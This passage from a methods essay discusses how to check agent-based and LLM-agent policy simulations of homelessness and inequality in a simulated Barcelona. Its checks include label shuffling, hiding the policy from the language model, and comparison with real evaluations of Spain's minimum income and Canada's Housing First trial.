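Landlords' reactions to the eviction ban reverse its direct effect. The ban saves ten tenants from eviction, but landlords who can no longer evict anyone become much more selective, and only two of the 20 homeless people find a room. The city ends up with 18 homeless people instead of 15, which contradicts the experts.

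This result shows that the rule for how landlords react needs checking. A modeller wrote that rule, so the result doesn't show that the experts are wrong about any real city. If a survey found that landlords still accepted 12 of the 20 people, the ban would leave only eight homeless and the experts' label would be right.

It isn't always obvious what to hold fixed. An agent in prison cannot go to work as it did in the original run, so the researchers must decide beforehand whether to count its lost wages as a direct effect. In Barcelona, this decision would matter for the prison norm, which had the largest effect of the six norms.

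### How tax and benefit models do it

Economists who model taxes and benefits often make this separation. Cruces and colleagues combined EUROLAB with EUROMOD, which applies tax and benefit rules to households in a survey. EUROMOD alone estimates "morning-after" effects, before anyone reacts, and EUROLAB then estimates how people change their work.

The study examined a reform that Spain introduced in 2022. Until then, people on the minimum income lost a euro of benefit for every euro they earned, up to the guaranteed amount. Under the reform, someone whose yearly earnings rise by less than 60% of the guaranteed amount can keep the whole benefit for up to two years. People whose earnings stay the same gain nothing, so nearly all of the reform's predicted effect depends on people deciding to work more.

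The results show how much each further assumption matters. Among the poorest fifth of the sample, the model predicted 2.6% more women and 1.8% more men in work or looking for it. These figures fell to 1.5% and 0.9% when the model assumed that only 44% of eligible households claimed the benefit, close to the real share. Across the whole sample, predicted employment rose by 0.24% assuming there was a job for everyone who wanted one, and by 0.22% after allowing for lower wages. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.313 to 0.311, but Cruces and colleagues do not split this change into direct effects and people's reactions. Readers could have seen at once which results needed a simulation if there had been a similar breakdown for Barcelona.

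### Shuffle the labels and remove policies

Once they have the results, the researchers can test how much the match between labels and outcomes depends on chance or on a few policies.

To test the labels by shuffling them, researchers first calculate the difference between the average outcome of the policies labelled harmful and that of the rest. They then reassign the labels in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Six norms with three labelled harmful allow only 20 assignments, but 12 policies with six labelled harmful allow 924.

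Related policies reduce this number. Suppose the 12 policies form four groups of three, such as three fines with almost the same code, and every policy in a group has the same label. It then makes sense to shuffle the labels between whole groups, which leaves only six assignments, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

Shuffling can show that a match may be luck, but it cannot detect circularity.

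Removing one policy at a time shows whether a result depends on a single policy, but it can miss a result that depends on two. In Aguilera and colleagues' results, the three discriminatory norms, each applied alone, raised the Gini coefficient by an average of 8.8%. Without the prison norm, that average is 4.1%, and without unemployment benefit, the other group's average is 3.5%. The remaining difference of 0.6 points is far too small to be meaningful with ten runs per norm, but removing only one of the two norms would have left a wider gap.

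### Hide the policy from the language model

With LLM agents, the researchers can also check whether the simulation responds to the policy at all. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, developed such a check for models that predict the results of clinical trials. He made two versions of each model's input, one with the treatment and one with every description of it removed, and compared the errors:

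$$\text{interventional skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error with the treatment shown}}{\text{mean squared error with the treatment hidden}}$$

A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment did not improve the predictions. One conventional machine-learning model, trained on thousands of past results, scored −0.12 because it predicted worse when it knew the treatment. It removed 21% of the error of a trivial guess when it knew the treatment and 30% when it didn't. It had learned what trials of a given disease and design usually find, but nothing useful about the drugs. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20, so its error was about a fifth lower when it knew the treatment than when it didn't.

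Koyun also swapped the descriptions of the treatment and comparison groups, and Claude's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. When he substituted an unrelated drug, the predictions were worse than when he named no drug. Both results suggest that the model used the information about the treatment.

The same check would work for a simulated city. The researchers could run the agents with the fine described, with it hidden, and with an irrelevant parking rule in its place. If homelessness rises equally in all three, the fine isn't the cause.

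But hiding a policy completely is difficult. With the treatment removed, a language model could still infer the class of drug from the disease and the patients 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A description of people queuing outside a hostel for a breath test would similarly reveal the hostel's sobriety rule. Koyun's score is therefore a lower bound on how much the prediction depends on the treatment.

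Renaming a policy while keeping its content can show whether agents react to a familiar name, but not whether they recognise the details. Swapping the underlying language model can reveal that a result depends on one company's product, as it did in the robustness audit by Ye and colleagues. If several models agree because they were trained on the same charity reports, neither change would reveal it.

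### Testing the model against Spain's minimum income

These checks only test what happens in the simulation. To learn whether the model or the experts are right about real people, the researchers need evaluations of real policies.

Spain's national minimum income, introduced in 2020, is a close counterpart to the minimum income norm. By June 2026 it reached more than 2.6 million people in 860,458 households, according to the Spanish Ministry of Inclusion's *El Ingreso Mínimo Vital llega en junio a más de 2.6 millones* (2026). Bilbao-Goyoaga Zabala estimated its effect on poverty with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of places without the policy, chosen to match the earlier trend in the place that adopted it. The benefit made no significant difference to the poverty rate, the poverty gap or average income in its first two years, though households felt better off financially.

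The Barcelona model, in which the minimum income failed to reduce inequality or bankruptcy, could match this result for the wrong reason. Its simulated program pays every eligible agent automatically, while in Spain many eligible households never apply. El Cronista reports an estimate by AIReF, Spain's independent fiscal authority, that the benefit reaches only 21.3% of households at risk of poverty, although its design would allow it to reach 54.6%. *Determinants of IMV take-up among homeless people in Spain* suggests automatic payment as a remedy, so the Barcelona model has in effect simulated a proposed reform. A fair test would put the real claim rate into the model and compare its predictions with the evaluation.

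Evaluations of how the benefit affects work could test the rival theories. Bilbao-Goyoaga Zabala compared changes in regions whose earlier benefits had differed, and found that more generous support increased unemployment among people living alone but did not make them leave the labour force. Ara's *Receiving the minimum living wage reduces the likelihood of working* reports AIReF's finding that the benefit lowers the probability of working by three percentage points, or 12%. In the Barcelona model, employed agents must go to work whatever benefits they could claim, so both findings count against its account of behaviour.

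AIReF also found that the effect persisted after the reform that let people keep more of their earnings, and that it was especially strong for single parents, the group Cruces and colleagues had expected to respond most to the reform. The two results don't directly conflict, because AIReF measured the effect of receiving the benefit, while Cruces and colleagues compared the benefit with and without the reform. People might have worked even less without the reform. Still, AIReF's finding fits the theory of distrustful claimants better than the idea that a better incentive quickly solves the problem.

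FECYT (2025), Spain's science foundation, published a plan for a further study of the reform, which may compare people just on either side of a cut-off (a regression discontinuity). The government changed the rules for combining work and benefits again in March 2026, as El Cronista reports, and modellers could publish their predictions about the new rules now, before anyone evaluates the change. Spain's Inclusion Policy Lab has also funded 32 pilot programmes, each with a randomised trial. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, has summarised the 18 that aimed to help people into work. A team that has not read the results could try to predict them from the designs alone.

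### Testing the housing norm against Housing First

Canada's Housing First trial could test the housing norm. Researchers randomly assigned homeless people with mental illness to the programme or the usual services. According to the Mental Health Commission of Canada, 62% of the Housing First group had a home throughout the last six months of the study, compared with 31% of the usual-services group. Over those months, 16% of the Housing First group and 46% of the others had no home at any time.

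The simulated norm is more successful than the real programme because it gives every homeless agent a home after a month. In the real programme, 62% of participants had stable housing, but so did nearly a third of the comparison group without it, so the programme's effect was 31 percentage points. A model in which homeless people never find a home by themselves would exaggerate this effect even if it matched the 62% for participants.

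The trial can test predictions about who stays housed, but not about inequality across a city. Its participants all had a mental illness, and a programme for everyone who is homeless might also push up rents. None of these evaluations cover fines or prison, which the experts had labelled harmful. To evaluate those policies, the researchers might have to compare cities that introduced fines at different times, but police records may not show who was homeless.

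### What the redesign costs

Five people wrote the Barcelona paper. The redesigned study needs labellers, informants, programmers, judges and a rival team, which could easily mean 15 people. A small group can still do the easiest parts. Publishing the labels and predictions with a date takes a day or two, the fixed-behaviour baseline reuses existing code, and adding a few disputed policies takes much less work than building a second model. If I could do only one of these, I would choose the baseline, because it shows which of the other checks are worth doing.

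Data are harder to get. Even in a national survey of about 20,000 working-age people, Cruces and colleagues had only 950 who were eligible for the minimum income, and they warn readers to treat their estimates cautiously. Household surveys entirely miss people who sleep outside. A second model helps little without the data to tell which of the two is better.

The most serious drawback of keeping programmers apart from the experts is losing the experts' help. Officials caught gaps in the graduation simulation that its programmers had missed, and a lawyer would probably have questioned the Barcelona run that included prison for unpaid fines but no fines. Without this help, programmers will make more mistakes like these, and a contradiction caused by a coding mistake is useless as a check on the experts.

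A reasonable compromise is to let the experts check the simulation's rules but not its results. Before the first policy run, they could correct the rules about who gets fined, how long registration takes, or what happens to someone who cannot pay. The researchers would then freeze the code, run it and publish the outcomes. If the experts still object, the researchers can build a revised version and publish both, with the reason for every change. Readers could then see whether the simulation's results matched the experts' judgements from the start or only after the revision.
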